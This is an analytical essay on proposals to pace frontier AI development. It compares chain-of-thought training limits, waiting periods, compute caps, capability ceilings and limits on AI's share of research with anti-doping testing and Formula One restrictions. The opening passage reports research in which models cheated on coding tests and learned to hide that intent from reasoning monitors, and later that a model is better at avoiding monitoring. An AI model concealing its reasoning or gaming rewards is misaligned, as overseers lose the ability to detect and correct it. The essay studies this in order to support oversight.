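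The advice came from an experiment that Baker and colleagues (2025) published at the same time. They had one language model read the reasoning of another as it worked on coding tasks. The reasoning was often candid, and a model about to subvert a test might write "Let's hack". When the researchers penalized such thoughts in training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the model learned to hide its intent. Later that year, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and a large group of colleagues from several AI companies and research institutes warned that the ability to monitor a model's reasoning is fragile, and asked developers to consider how their training choices affect it.

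A developer has a reason to ignore this advice if its rivals do. OpenAI found that training the chain of thought directly may improve performance in the short run, while readable reasoning mostly benefits safety.

As written, the advice would make a poor rule, because "strong" and "directly" leave room for argument. A stricter version is easy to state. Let x be the task, c the chain of thought, a the final answer and R the reward. The developer complies if

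R(x, c, a) = R(x, c′, a)

for every pair of chains of thought c and c′. In words, replacing the reasoning while keeping the answer must leave the score unchanged. An assessor inside the company could check this by swapping the reasoning in recorded training episodes and running the scoring program again. Someone outside would see only the finished model, and a model that never writes "Let's hack" may be well behaved or may have learned to keep quiet.

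A company could break this rule by mistake. Suppose it uses a second model to grade answers, and a small program removes the chain of thought before the grader sees anything. An engineer changes the marker that separates reasoning from answer and forgets to update that program, so the grader now reads the reasoning too. It gives low marks whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, and over thousands of episodes the model stops mentioning shortcuts. The fault is hard to notice because the model appears to be improving. A rule that punished only deliberate breaches would not cover this case, although the damage is the same.

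The strict rule would also ban some harmless practices. A developer that deducts points for long reasoning, to save computing costs, makes the reward depend on the chain of thought. The drafters would need something like the salbutamol threshold, perhaps allowing penalties for length but not for content.

A company could follow the formula and still end up with a model whose reasoning is unreadable. It could train the model, without using any reward, to imitate examples whose reasoning staff have already cleaned up. It could also penalize the model for admitting to cheating in its final answer. Because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning, the model may then learn to conceal cheating in its reasoning too. Or the company could change the model's design so that it does more of its thinking without writing anything down. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* describes how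 leaked changes to the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra briefly made the model's monitorability look even worse than it was. Pachocki quickly corrected the impression, which might otherwise have set off a race to the bottom among developers. Still, Astra performs better than its predecessors but is also better at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

Complying is a fairly small burden for the developer. It gives up the short-run performance gain, and it needs a separate model to summarize or clean up the reasoning before customers see it, because unrestricted reasoning may contain material unfit for them.

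### A waiting period before a model works on its successors

Amodei's proposed speed limit would impose a waiting period on each new frontier model, during which it "cannot be used to enhance the capabilities" of later models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Mynavi News reports that in Anthropic's trial, the wait is 14 days from the end of training, with an exception for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that internal use of the model is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for any model much more capable than its predecessors, and to let the responsible agency extend it.

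How much a waiting period slows a developer depends on how much the new model speeds up research. Suppose its successor needs 120 days of research with the existing tools, and the new model makes research r times as fast. If the developer must wait w days before using the new model, the work takes w + (120 − w)/r days.

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
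| 1.2 times | 100 days | 102 days | 110 days | 115 days |
| 2 times | 60 days | 67 days | 90 days | 105 days |
| 10 times | 12 days | 25 days | 66 days | 93 days |

The wait slows research very little if a new model gives researchers only a little help, but a great deal if the model does most of the research. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. That figure covers all AI assistance, so a single new model presumably adds less, and Anthropic's 14-day wait probably delays it by only a few days per model at present.

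The waiting period also limits the speed of recursive self-improvement. In a chain where each model helps to build the next, a new model can appear at most once per period. That allows up to 26 successive models a year with a 14-day wait, 6 with 60 days and 4 with 90 days. A 14-day wait would still permit very rapid self-improvement if research ever became that fast, but staff would have two weeks to examine each model.

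The waiting period needs a defined starting point, and the developer controls when that point occurs. A half-trained model can already write useful code, so the drafters would have to cover use before training ends as well as after. They would also have to define "much more capable", because a company could otherwise reach the same capability through a series of modest upgrades, none of which triggers the wait.

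The exemption for safety work has the same problem as the therapeutic use exemption. Suppose the new model finds errors in the program that scores training tasks. Fixing them makes the next model less likely to learn to cheat, but also more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability research and safety research. The post also asks how outsiders would know that the company had delayed pretraining, since they didn't see the original start date and won't see the new one. It does accept that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

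### A cap on training compute

A cap would forbid any training run above a set number of operations. Formula One already limits the computing its teams may use for aerodynamic design. For AI, Keep the Future Human, an essay and campaign, proposes a reporting duty that could support a cap. Companies operating in the United States would register "all AI training runs estimated above" 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency. The essay notes that a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, had a weaker version with a threshold of 10^26. One more sentence, forbidding runs above a given figure, would turn the register into a cap.

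Limits on compute are appealing because compute has a unit of measurement and developers can estimate a run's size before they start. Compute also takes chips and electricity, which leave traces outside the company. But outsiders who see a large data centre can't tell what it is computing. Aditya Sinha writes in his New Indian Express column that a data centre training a successor model looks from outside exactly like one answering questions about recipes.

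A fixed cap also permits more capable models over time, because developers learn to get more out of each operation. If efficiency doubles every year, a run of 10^26 FLOP will after three years produce a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 at the start. To hold capability steady, the authority would have to halve the cap each year, reaching 1.25 × 10^25 after three years, and it would have to know the rate of improvement, which companies keep secret. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus says that much of the current acceleration seems to come from more efficient use of compute.

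Companies could also split the work into steps that each stay under the cap. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could spend 9 × 10^25 FLOP on training one model, the same amount on having it write training data, and the same amount on training a second model with that data, for a total of 2.7 × 10^26. Counting all the compute that contributed to a model would close this gap, but it would replace a simple measurement with disputes over which earlier models and data contributed.

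Under a binding cap, a developer gives up whatever it would have gained from larger models. The cap burdens companies that rely on scale more than those with efficient methods, which can get further within it. It also gives every company a strong reason to move its researchers into efficiency work, which undermines the cap faster. Amodei conceded in his September essay that limits on inputs may be "gameable", and in his November proposal he preferred capability thresholds to compute caps, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

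### A ceiling on capability

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and write that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". A week earlier, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a more specific version. He proposed common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone" (quoted in *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*, 2026).

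The Carnegie Endowment's earlier *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place". If the mitigations aren't ready, the developer delays development. This lets people agree on what to do if a danger arrives, even if they disagree about how soon it will.

OpenAI's contribution is a candidate for measuring X. Perplexity is a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p_i to the token that actually comes i-th in a text of n tokens, then

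log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n).

A lower score means better prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports scores on its main test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and 0.8 to choosing among 2.2. Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that new abilities have kept appearing as the score falls, including recent ones in mathematics and cybersecurity. He adds that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which score.

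A capability ceiling in these terms would set the lowest perplexity a model is allowed to have, and a developer close to it would want its model to look worse than it is. One way to do that is to use longer tokens. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, with logarithms that add up to −200. A model that splits the passage into 250 tokens scores 0.8, while one that splits it into 200 longer tokens scores 1.0 and appears much less capable. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. It is harder to stop a developer from choosing training data that leaves its model weak on the test set but strong elsewhere.

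Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges. Companies use different test sets and data, the score does not correspond to any task people care about, and nobody knows how low it can go, because real text is partly unpredictable. The last weakness matters a lot for setting a threshold. A fall from 0.80 to 0.75 removes half of the remaining error if the lowest possible score is 0.7, but only a sixth if it is 0.5.

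The most serious weakness on his list is that perplexity doesn't reflect what happens after pretraining. Letting a model reason before it answers makes it far more capable but doesn't change its score. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A perplexity ceiling set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years, including reasoning models. The limit would therefore have to rely heavily on the "other measurements" in Pachocki's sentence, which he doesn't specify there.

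Comparing companies may be easier. Microsoft ran its model MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's test set and got 0.819, close to the score of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays the criticism that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures because part of the measurement relies on the company's internal code. The article also notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit would lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

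For Y, the safeguards, OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can still follow what a model is doing. A developer that had trained its models to hide their reasoning might easily pass a careless test of monitorability, so the ceiling partly depends on the restriction on chain-of-thought training. The statement also concedes that applying the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

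Anthropic's experience shows how such judgement can drift when a company exercises it alone. In its 2023 safety policy, the company promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept its promise. Anthropic replied that it had revised the policy in October 2024 and that the current version defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. By Obsolete's account, that version still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests included in the original promise. Their disagreement over whether this was a breach suggests that the commitment was too loosely written and too easy to amend. Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law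 but follows a separate policy in practice.

A ceiling disadvantages the leading developer most, since its rivals can keep advancing until they reach it. Preparing the evidence also takes time and staff. Free Press Journal reported that Altman has accepted that safety cases and monitoring carry real costs and called pacing "well worth this cost". Publishing perplexity scores also shows competitors how far along a company is.

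### A limit on AI's share of research

The last candidate would limit recursive self-improvement directly by capping how much of a company's AI research its AI may do. Noah Smith, introducing Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement* on his blog, says the biggest question in the pacing debate is whether to curb this use of AI. The existing wording covers only the extreme case. OpenAI has written that "fully autonomous" self-improvement is not happening today and that developers should not pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely", as quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. A process would not be fully autonomous if an employee approved each step, even without reading it.

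A numerical limit would have more bite. Let s be the share of research that AI does, measured by how long people would need for the same work, and let AI do it k times as fast as people. If people do the rest at their usual speed and neither side can start before the other finishes, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − s) + s/k).

With s at 50% and k at 10, the factor is 1.8. The factor can't exceed 2 however fast the AI gets, because people still have to do their half of the work. With s at 90%, it could approach 10. A share limit therefore caps the speed of research without requiring anyone to measure how good the models are, which none of the other four limits does.

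Unfortunately, the share is very hard to measure. In the example with s at 50% and k at 10, AI takes up only 9% of the working time because it finishes so quickly, so a company could report either 50% or 9% for the same research. Counting lines of code would give another answer and would miss the choice of which experiments to run, which may matter more. The formula uses s, which depends on how long people would have taken, and after a few years of working with AI nobody will have a reliable estimate of that.

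A company could also stay within the limit by hiring people to do work that contributes nothing, which would raise the reported human share. An outsider would see job advertisements and published papers, but very little of how the work gets done. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists AI self-improvement among the capabilities the company tracks, but this measures what a model could do, not how much of the work staff let it do. Complying with a share limit could also slow development considerably. If Anthropic's models do improve nearly twice as fast with AI help, a limit strict enough to remove that help would cut the pace almost in half, and its engineers would have to go back to writing code by hand.

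### Following the danger or following what can be seen

Limits on capability and on AI's role in research come closest to the danger, but they are the hardest to check. Compute is easier to measure but only loosely connected with the danger. Arms control faced the same choice with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 5 August 1963, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. Sinha writes in The New Indian Express that the treaty "banned only what could be seen". The other side could detect an atmospheric test from far away, while an underground one was hard to tell from an earthquake without inspectors on the spot.

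He means this as a warning to Amodei, who has offered the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit on self-improvement. SALT capped missiles, which satellites can count, but nobody can count a rate of self-improvement from anywhere. The criticism is right about satellites but weaker against a regime with assessors inside the companies, who could see training logs and internal use, though they would still need a definition of what to count.

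The treaty is also a better precedent than Sinha's summary suggests. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive fallout over people who had no part in the arms race, so the most visible tests also did the most immediate harm. The superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing weapons, so the treaty reduced fallout but did little to curb the arms race. The value of a limit on visible activity depends on how much of the harm that activity causes. In AI, the visible activity is the public release of a model, but the worry behind pacing is mostly about training and internal use. A rule that covered only releases would leave developers free to train models and use them internally, the equivalent of underground testing, without slowing down.

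The other extreme is a ban defined by its outcome, such as the Casar–Sanders bill against AI too powerful for humans to control, which Common Dreams describes as permanent. Such a ban targets the danger directly, but a developer can't tell beforehand whether a training run will break the law, because it learns what a model can do only after building it. Proof that people can't control a system might come only after they have lost control of it. Until then, each company could honestly claim that its own model was controllable, and a court would have to decide between experts.

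Supporters of a ban reasonably reply that a precise rule lets a company's lawyers see exactly where the limit is, and the ways around the compute cap and the waiting period suggest they would use that knowledge to avoid it. For most products, society can fix such gaps after someone exploits them. But if one breach could be catastrophic, a broad prohibition with a wide safety margin may be better, even though it also stops some harmless projects. This argument is persuasive about what the law should aim at, but inspectors at a data centre still need something to measure.

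The Prohibited List combines the two approaches. Broad criteria guide the people who write it, while athletes and laboratories deal only with the entries. A law could likewise state that its purpose is to prevent uncontrollable AI, and let an agency set checkable limits and revise them as methods change. Amodei's plan includes part of this, since a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds. Diario TI reports that his example of such an agency is CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, and that he gives no values for the thresholds.

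An annual revision would be slow for this purpose because a developer may go through several models in a year. The agency would need a counterpart to the clause on unapproved drugs. No developer could use a substantially new training method on a frontier model until someone had examined it. This rule would cover techniques nobody has thought of yet, but it would also delay many harmless improvements, and each company would have to show the examiner the methods it most wants to keep from its competitors.

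## How sport tests for doping, and how much it catches

A list of banned drugs is useful only if testers can get a sample from the right athlete at the right time. Many drugs help athletes during months of training and have left the body by the day of the race. Testing only at competitions would therefore mostly catch athletes who stopped taking the drugs too late.

### From the testing pool to the result

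When a distance runner reaches the world's top twenty, her national agency or international federation puts her in its registered testing pool, the group it most wants to be able to test without warning. She must then file her whereabouts in advance, including where she will sleep, train and compete, and name one hour of every day when testers can find her at a stated place. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* describes this requirement for American athletes in the highest risk group, and notes that testers come on only some of those days.

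If an officer comes during the hour an athlete has specified and she isn't there, that counts as a missed test. Wrong or late information counts as a filing failure. Any three of these within twelve months bring a sanction, even if she has never failed a drug test. Chronicle.lu reported that every sample Luxembourg's national agency analysed in 2024 was negative, but two athletes were suspended for whereabouts violations. Without this rule, a doping athlete could avoid a test by not answering the door. Even with it, she can do so twice in a year without a sanction, which is a weakness if she would test positive for only a few days at a time.

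Agencies now do much of their testing away from competitions. UK Anti-Doping carried out 74% of its tests out of competition in the last quarter of 2025. The International Testing Agency (2025), which tests for many sports federations, collected over 44,400 samples in 2024, 54.6% of them out of competition.

When the officer finds the runner, someone watches her urinate so that she can't substitute another person's urine. She divides the sample between two bottles, A and B, and seals both. They must go to a laboratory that WADA has accredited. The bottles carry a code number and no name, so the laboratory staff don't know whose sample they have. The staff open only the A bottle. They separate the chemicals in it, measure the masses of the molecules and their fragments, and compare them with those of listed drugs and what those drugs break down into. If they find a match, they repeat the analysis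 on a fresh portion before reporting an "adverse analytical finding".

The agency then checks whether she has a medical exemption. If she doesn't, she can ask the laboratory to analyse the B sample, and she or her representative may watch. If B does not confirm A, the case based on that sample normally ends. The second bottle protects her against a mix-up or contamination in the laboratory, but not against contaminated food, because both bottles hold the same urine.

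Many suspicious results end without a penalty. Germany's agency counted 73 possible violations in 2025, according to Sport1's *NADA-Bericht* (2026). Of these, 27 were covered by medical exemptions, 16 turned out not to be violations, 25 led to sanctions and 5 were still open. The agency also recorded 294 missed tests and filing failures, most of them presumably due to forgetfulness. It carried out 12,145 controls on a budget of about €13 million, or roughly €1,070 per control and €520,000 per sanction, although the budget also pays for other work.

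### The chance of catching someone

Suppose a drug is detectable for two days after each dose and an athlete takes it once every 40 days. An unannounced test on a random day then has a 2/40 chance of catching her, or 5%, even if the laboratory never misses the drug. The chance that at least one of ten independent tests catches her is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40.

With twenty tests, the chance of catching the athlete is 64%. Suppose instead that a better laboratory method extends the detection window from two days to ten. Each test then has a 25% chance of catching her, and ten tests catch her with probability 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. In this example, lengthening the window helps far more than adding tests. If somebody warns her when the testers are coming, all of these probabilities can fall to zero.

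For a cheat who loses her gain if caught, the further penalty needed to deter her falls from 19 times that gain to 1.5 times when the probability of detection rises from 5% to 40%.

But ten tests of the same athlete may not be independent. Suppose half of all dopers use a drug that each test has a 10% chance of detecting, and the other half use one that no laboratory can detect. Each test still catches 5% of dopers on average, but ten tests catch 65% of the first half and none of the second, or about 33% of all dopers. More tests could never raise the total above 50%. The athletes using the undetectable drug are likely to be those with the most money and the best advice.

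Some athletes are rarely tested in training. UA.News' *Only 4 of 16 Russian weightlifters tested out of competition* (2026) relays a finding by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle about the team Russia sent to the 2026 world championships. In the first nine months of the year, the International Testing Agency had tested only 4 of the 16 out of competition, but it had tested all 13 North Korean lifters at least once. It tested all 16 Russians at the venue before they competed. Rob Koehler of the athletes' group Global Athlete called the gap unacceptable because drugs in strength sports help most during training, and some steroids are harder to detect by the time of the competition. Russia's own anti-doping agency had collected hundreds of samples from weightlifters that year, but WADA has suspended it and currently can't visit Russia to check on it.

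A more sensitive test also puts clean athletes at risk if it produces more false alarms. If 50 of 10,000 tested athletes (0.5%) are doping, a test with 20% sensitivity flags 10 of them. With a specificity of 99.9%, it also wrongly flags one in a thousand clean athletes, or about 10 of the other 9,950, so about half of the athletes it flags are innocent.

If 14% of the athletes were doping, the same test would flag 280 dopers and about 9 clean athletes, so only 3% of its positives would be false. A single positive result is therefore stronger evidence when doping is more common. The error rate of one in a thousand is illustrative, and the repeat analysis and the B sample should push the real rate of laboratory errors well below it.

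### The biological passport

The athlete biological passport, which began in 2009, records measurements from an athlete's blood or urine over months and years. Anti-doping bodies check it for changes that are hard to explain naturally. These changes can point to doping even after the drug itself is no longer detectable, because the effects of doping can last longer than the drug.

To find athletes who raise their red cell count with erythropoietin (EPO), laboratories measure haemoglobin (H, in grams per litre of blood), the protein in those cells that carries oxygen, and the percentage of red cells that are newly formed (R). One of the standard scores combines the two as

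H − 60√R.

Suppose our runner normally has H = 145 and R = 1, which gives a score of 85. During a course of EPO she might have H = 150 and R = 2.25, which lowers the score to 60. After she stops, her haemoglobin stays high for a while, and her body makes fewer new cells in response. With H = 160 and R = 0.36, the score is 124. By then the EPO may have left her body, but her blood still looks unusual.

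Software first compares an athlete's values with the range found in other athletes. As her samples accumulate, it narrows this to the range expected for her, and experts consider whether illness or altitude training could explain an outlier. An unusual profile can support a sanction by itself, or testers can use it to decide whom to test next. In Athletics Africa's *WADA highlights recent Athlete Biological Passport use wins*, WADA calls the second use a starting point for quick, targeted tests while a drug is still detectable. In 2023, WADA added blood markers for steroids and a growth hormone module to the passport. The module flagged a suspicious sample, and a different test on that sample led to the module's first doping case.

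Profiles can also expose swapped urine, because the values in someone else's sample don't fit the athlete's own history. Athletics officials used this kind of comparison to identify seven Russian athletes who had manipulated samples in 2007. In 2017, passport staff at the Cologne laboratory found many manipulated samples in weightlifting, which led to a covert WADA investigation into how lifters were substituting urine during collection.

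The passport provides less certain evidence than finding a drug in an athlete's sample. *Doping Prevalence in Sport from Indirect Estimation Models* (Sagoe, Cruyff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as highly sensitive to confounding factors and mainly used in endurance sports. An athlete who takes small, regular doses may also stay within her own range, especially if she was already doping when the agency took its first samples, which would distort her baseline.

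### Samples that wait for better tests

An agency can also freeze a sample and have it analysed again years later. The International Olympic Committee did this with samples from the 2008 Beijing and 2012 London Games, using methods that could detect longer-lasting breakdown products of steroids. Athletes who had passed the original tests lost dozens of medals, many of them in weightlifting.

If the original analysis has a 5% chance of catching a doper and a later one has a 25% chance, the two together catch her with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.75, or about 29%. Storing samples can also deter her, because she can't check her drug against a method that nobody has invented yet. But the deterrent weakens with delay, because she may have retired and enjoyed the prize money and sponsorship by the time the result arrives. The clean athlete who finished behind her will also have missed a place on the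 podium.

Storage also requires a guess about which samples will be worth reopening. Sport Ireland put 108 into long-term storage in 2024.

### How many dopers the tests miss

WADA's figures for 2024, published in December 2025, cover 297,965 samples, 3.2% more than in 2023, according to Magyar Hírlap's *Dopping 2024* (2025). *Activity Report 2025* (2026), from the French anti-doping agency AFLD, gives WADA's worldwide rate of adverse findings for 2024 as 0.78%. That is about 2,320 samples. The rate for 2023 was 0.80%.

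This rate is a poor measure of how common doping is or how well the system works. India's agency had 260 positive results from 7,113 samples in 2024, or 3.7%, according to Dawn's *WADA names India worst doping offender for third straight year* (2025). UK Anti-Doping had 5 adverse findings from 2,151 tests in the last quarter of 2025, or 0.2%. The difference may arise because Indian athletes dope more, Indian testers choose better targets, or British dopers are better at avoiding detection. When sanctions rose by a fifth in 2023, WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, called the increase in violations "a positive sign that the system is catching more violators", as The Sports Examiner reported, but it could equally have meant that more people were breaking the rules.

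To find out how many athletes dope, researchers have to ask them in a way that makes it safe to answer. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich, Pope and colleagues, 2018) reports on surveys that did this in 2011 with 2,167 athletes at the World Championships in Athletics in Daegu, South Korea, and the Pan-Arab Games in Doha, Qatar. Over 93% of the athletes approached agreed to take part.

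Each athlete thought of someone whose birthday they knew. If the birthday fell between the 1st and the 10th of the month, the athlete answered whether it was in the first half of the year. If it fell later, the athlete answered whether they had knowingly used a prohibited substance or method in the past 12 months. The researchers saw only "yes" or "no", so they couldn't tell which question the athlete had answered.

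They could still work out the total. The chance p of getting the doping question is 0.671, and about half of those who get the birthday question should say yes. If λ is the overall share of yes answers, the estimated share of dopers is

π = (λ − 0.5(1 − p))/p.

Out of 1,000 athletes, 329 get the birthday question and about 165 of them say yes. If there are 457 yes answers altogether, the other 292 must come from the 671 athletes who got the doping question, so about 44% of that group said yes.

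The published estimates were 43.6% in Daegu and 57.1% in Doha. Drug tests at the same events were positive for 2 of 440 athletes (0.5%) in Daegu and 24 of 670 (3.6%) in Doha.

Tired or hurried athletes may have pressed buttons without reading the questions. Random pressing would barely change the Daegu estimate, because it pulls results towards 50% and the published figure was already 43.6%. Pressing "yes" every time is a more serious problem. If 22% of athletes had done so, a true doping rate of 21% would have produced the published figure. Ulrich and colleagues found higher estimates among the fastest respondents, possibly because athletes had to press "yes" twice to start the survey. After removing the fastest 30% or more, they got estimates of 30–31% for Daegu and 45–49% for Doha, and concluded that at least 30% of athletes at Daegu and 45% at Doha had doped.

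Andrea Petróczi, one of the authors, had tried another method at both events. Her survey gave each athlete five statements, four about birthdays and one about doping, and asked only how many were true. On average, two of the birthday statements should be true, so any excess over two would estimate the share of athletes who had doped. The observed averages were 1.80 in Daegu and 1.95 in Doha, which would imply negative doping rates.

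Petróczi, Cruyff and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden figures*, made these data usable by assuming that some athletes had ignored the instructions and picked a low total at random. Their new estimates were 21.2% for Daegu and 10.6% for Doha. They warned against assuming that the higher of two estimates is closer to the truth.

Ulrich, Cléret and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Prevalence of Doping Among Elite Athletes*, replied that athletes adding up true statements in their heads could easily have lost count. Under that assumption, the same answers gave doping estimates of 36.7% and 39.9%. The two explanations fitted the full data about equally well. They also showed that if 55% of athletes doped but a quarter of the true statements went uncounted, Petróczi's model would estimate only 11.2%.

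A question in Doha about vitamin, mineral and herbal supplements was the only check on the two methods. Other research finds that about 70% of elite athletes take these supplements. The 2018 method gave 70%, while Petróczi's gave 8.6%, which is hard to believe and counts heavily against her low figures for doping. The check is weaker evidence that the higher doping figures are right, because people who press "yes" without reading also raise the estimate for supplements. A question about something rare would have tested for that error better.

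Estimates of doping can vary widely with the survey method, even when the athletes are the same. Petróczi and colleagues describe another study in which one group answered both kinds of survey, and the estimate for past-year doping was 12.8% with one and 55.4% with the other. In a talk about her own results, Petróczi made the point that conflicting measurements leave it unclear which is right.

The broadest estimate comes from a meta-analysis by Sagoe and colleagues, who include Petróczi and share her connection with WADA's working group on prevalence. It pools 34 studies that used such indirect questions. It estimates that 14.1% of competitive athletes in multi-sport samples had doped in the past year (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 21.1%). These athletes range from local to international level, so the rate among the very best could be higher or lower. In the studies that measured compliance,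 an average of 29% of respondents had not followed the instructions.

It is therefore uncertain whether a fifth or nearly half of the athletes in Daegu had doped, but on either estimate the tests missed most of them. Even the bottom of Petróczi's confidence interval, 9.7%, is about twenty times the rate of positive tests. The evidence from Doha is less clear, because her interval there starts at 1.8%, below the 3.6% who tested positive. The comparison also makes the tests look slightly worse than they were, because the survey covered a whole year, and an athlete who had stopped months earlier could truthfully report doping and still give a clean sample.

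### What investigators and informants found

Two of the best-known doping cases began or ended with someone disclosing what they knew. In one, BALCO, a supplement company in California, supplied leading athletes with a steroid that ordinary tests missed. Laboratories could have found it earlier, but they didn't know it existed. A coach sent the US Anti-Doping Agency a used syringe containing traces of the drug, and a laboratory in Los Angeles identified the molecule and developed a test. The agency then had existing samples reanalysed, and several tested positive.

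Lance Armstrong passed test after test while winning the Tour de France. The US Anti-Doping Agency later built its case largely on sworn statements from his former teammates, along with financial records and blood data. The teammates described transfusions, hiding from testers and infusions of salt water to dilute the blood before a test. Armstrong lost all his Tour titles and later admitted doping. Cycling has far better tests now, but in December 2026 the anti-doping group MPCC was still urging the sport to "face reality" (Kinsella, 2026, *'Doping has not disappeared from the peloton'*).

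Informants often come forward years after the doping, usually following a quarrel, a ban or a subpoena, and there may be no one to inform on an athlete who dopes alone. Investigators also need independent evidence, since a rival or a former teammate can lie.

### Which methods need a trace in the body

Urine and blood tests work only while the drug or its breakdown products remain in the body. The biological passport works only if the drug's effects outlast the drug itself. Reanalysis can find a drug only if the stored sample contained a trace when the athlete gave it, so it can't help if the sample was collected after the drug had cleared.

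Whereabouts filings and surprise visits serve mainly to get a sample while any banned substance is still detectable. They also rely on the fact that an athlete can be in only one place at a time. The rule on missed tests penalizes absence, whatever a sample would have shown. The precautions around the two sample bottles, such as seals, code numbers and a second portion for the accused, would work for any evidence that people can copy or divide and lock away.

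Testimony and records do not depend on traces of a drug in the athlete's body, so investigators could question Armstrong's teammates long after the drugs had left his blood.

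## Caps and tests on engineering companies in Formula One and the car industry

A Formula One team is a company with hundreds of engineers, secret designs and rivals within a few tenths of a second a lap, so it resembles a frontier AI developer more than a sprinter does. Its research can't be detected with a blood test, as doping can. The sport's governing body, the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), limits that research by rationing the hours, computing and money that go into it.

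### Rationing the wind tunnel and the computer

The shape of a racing car determines how hard the air presses it onto the road, and so how fast it can corner. Engineers test shapes with scale models in a wind tunnel or with computer simulations of airflow, called computational fluid dynamics (CFD). Formula One's aerodynamic testing restrictions cap both. The current rulebook, the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), divides the year into six testing periods of roughly eight to ten weeks and sets each team's allowance by its place in the championship. The team in first place gets 70% of the standard amount, and the share rises by five percentage points per place, up to 115% for the team in tenth or any new team.

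| Limit per testing period | 1st place (70%) | 7th place (100%) | 10th place or new team (115%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind-tunnel runs | 224 | 320 | 368 |
| Hours with the wind on | 56 | 80 | 92 |
| Hours of tunnel occupancy | 280 | 400 | 460 |
| New car shapes simulated | 1,400 | 2,000 | 2,300 |
| Computing, in million unit-hours | 4.2 | 6 | 6.9 |

The FIA introduced the sliding scale in 2021 and recalculates it twice a year, according to The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026*. The first version was gentler, giving the champion 90% and the last team 112.5%. Mitchell calculates in *2021 vision* that Mercedes could make 36 wind-tunnel runs a week that year and Williams 45. James Allison, then Mercedes's technical director, expected that getting more out of each run would soften the cut and "maybe even completely offset" it.

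A similar scale for AI would give the leading developer the least computing power. Racing teams accept theirs partly because they sell a shared product, which close races make more valuable. AI companies don't earn anything from close competition with one another, so the leader would have much less reason to agree.

Teams could get around the limits by having someone else do the testing, so the rules also cover contractors, affiliates, and any outside body that tests for its own purposes and later passes the results to a team. Each team may use only one wind tunnel in a twelve-month period and must name it to the FIA.

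The same rulebook requires every team to shut down for 14 consecutive days in July or August (13 if the calendar is tight) and for nine days from 24 December. During a shutdown, a team may not run a wind tunnel or a simulation for its Formula One car, and its designers, including contractors, may not work. The FIA allows a few exceptions, such as repairs to a badly damaged car. These pauses are easy to accept because they are short, apply to every team, and end on known dates. None of the pauses AI companies took in 2026 had all three features.

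### How the computing unit was gamed

The FIA used to measure simulation in teraflops, or trillions of arithmetic operations per second. In 2014 it put wind-tunnel time and computing under one cap. A team's average weekly hours with the wind on, added to its teraflops, could not exceed 30, according to Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014*. By 2015 a team could have 25 hours a week, 25 teraflops, or a mixture of the two.

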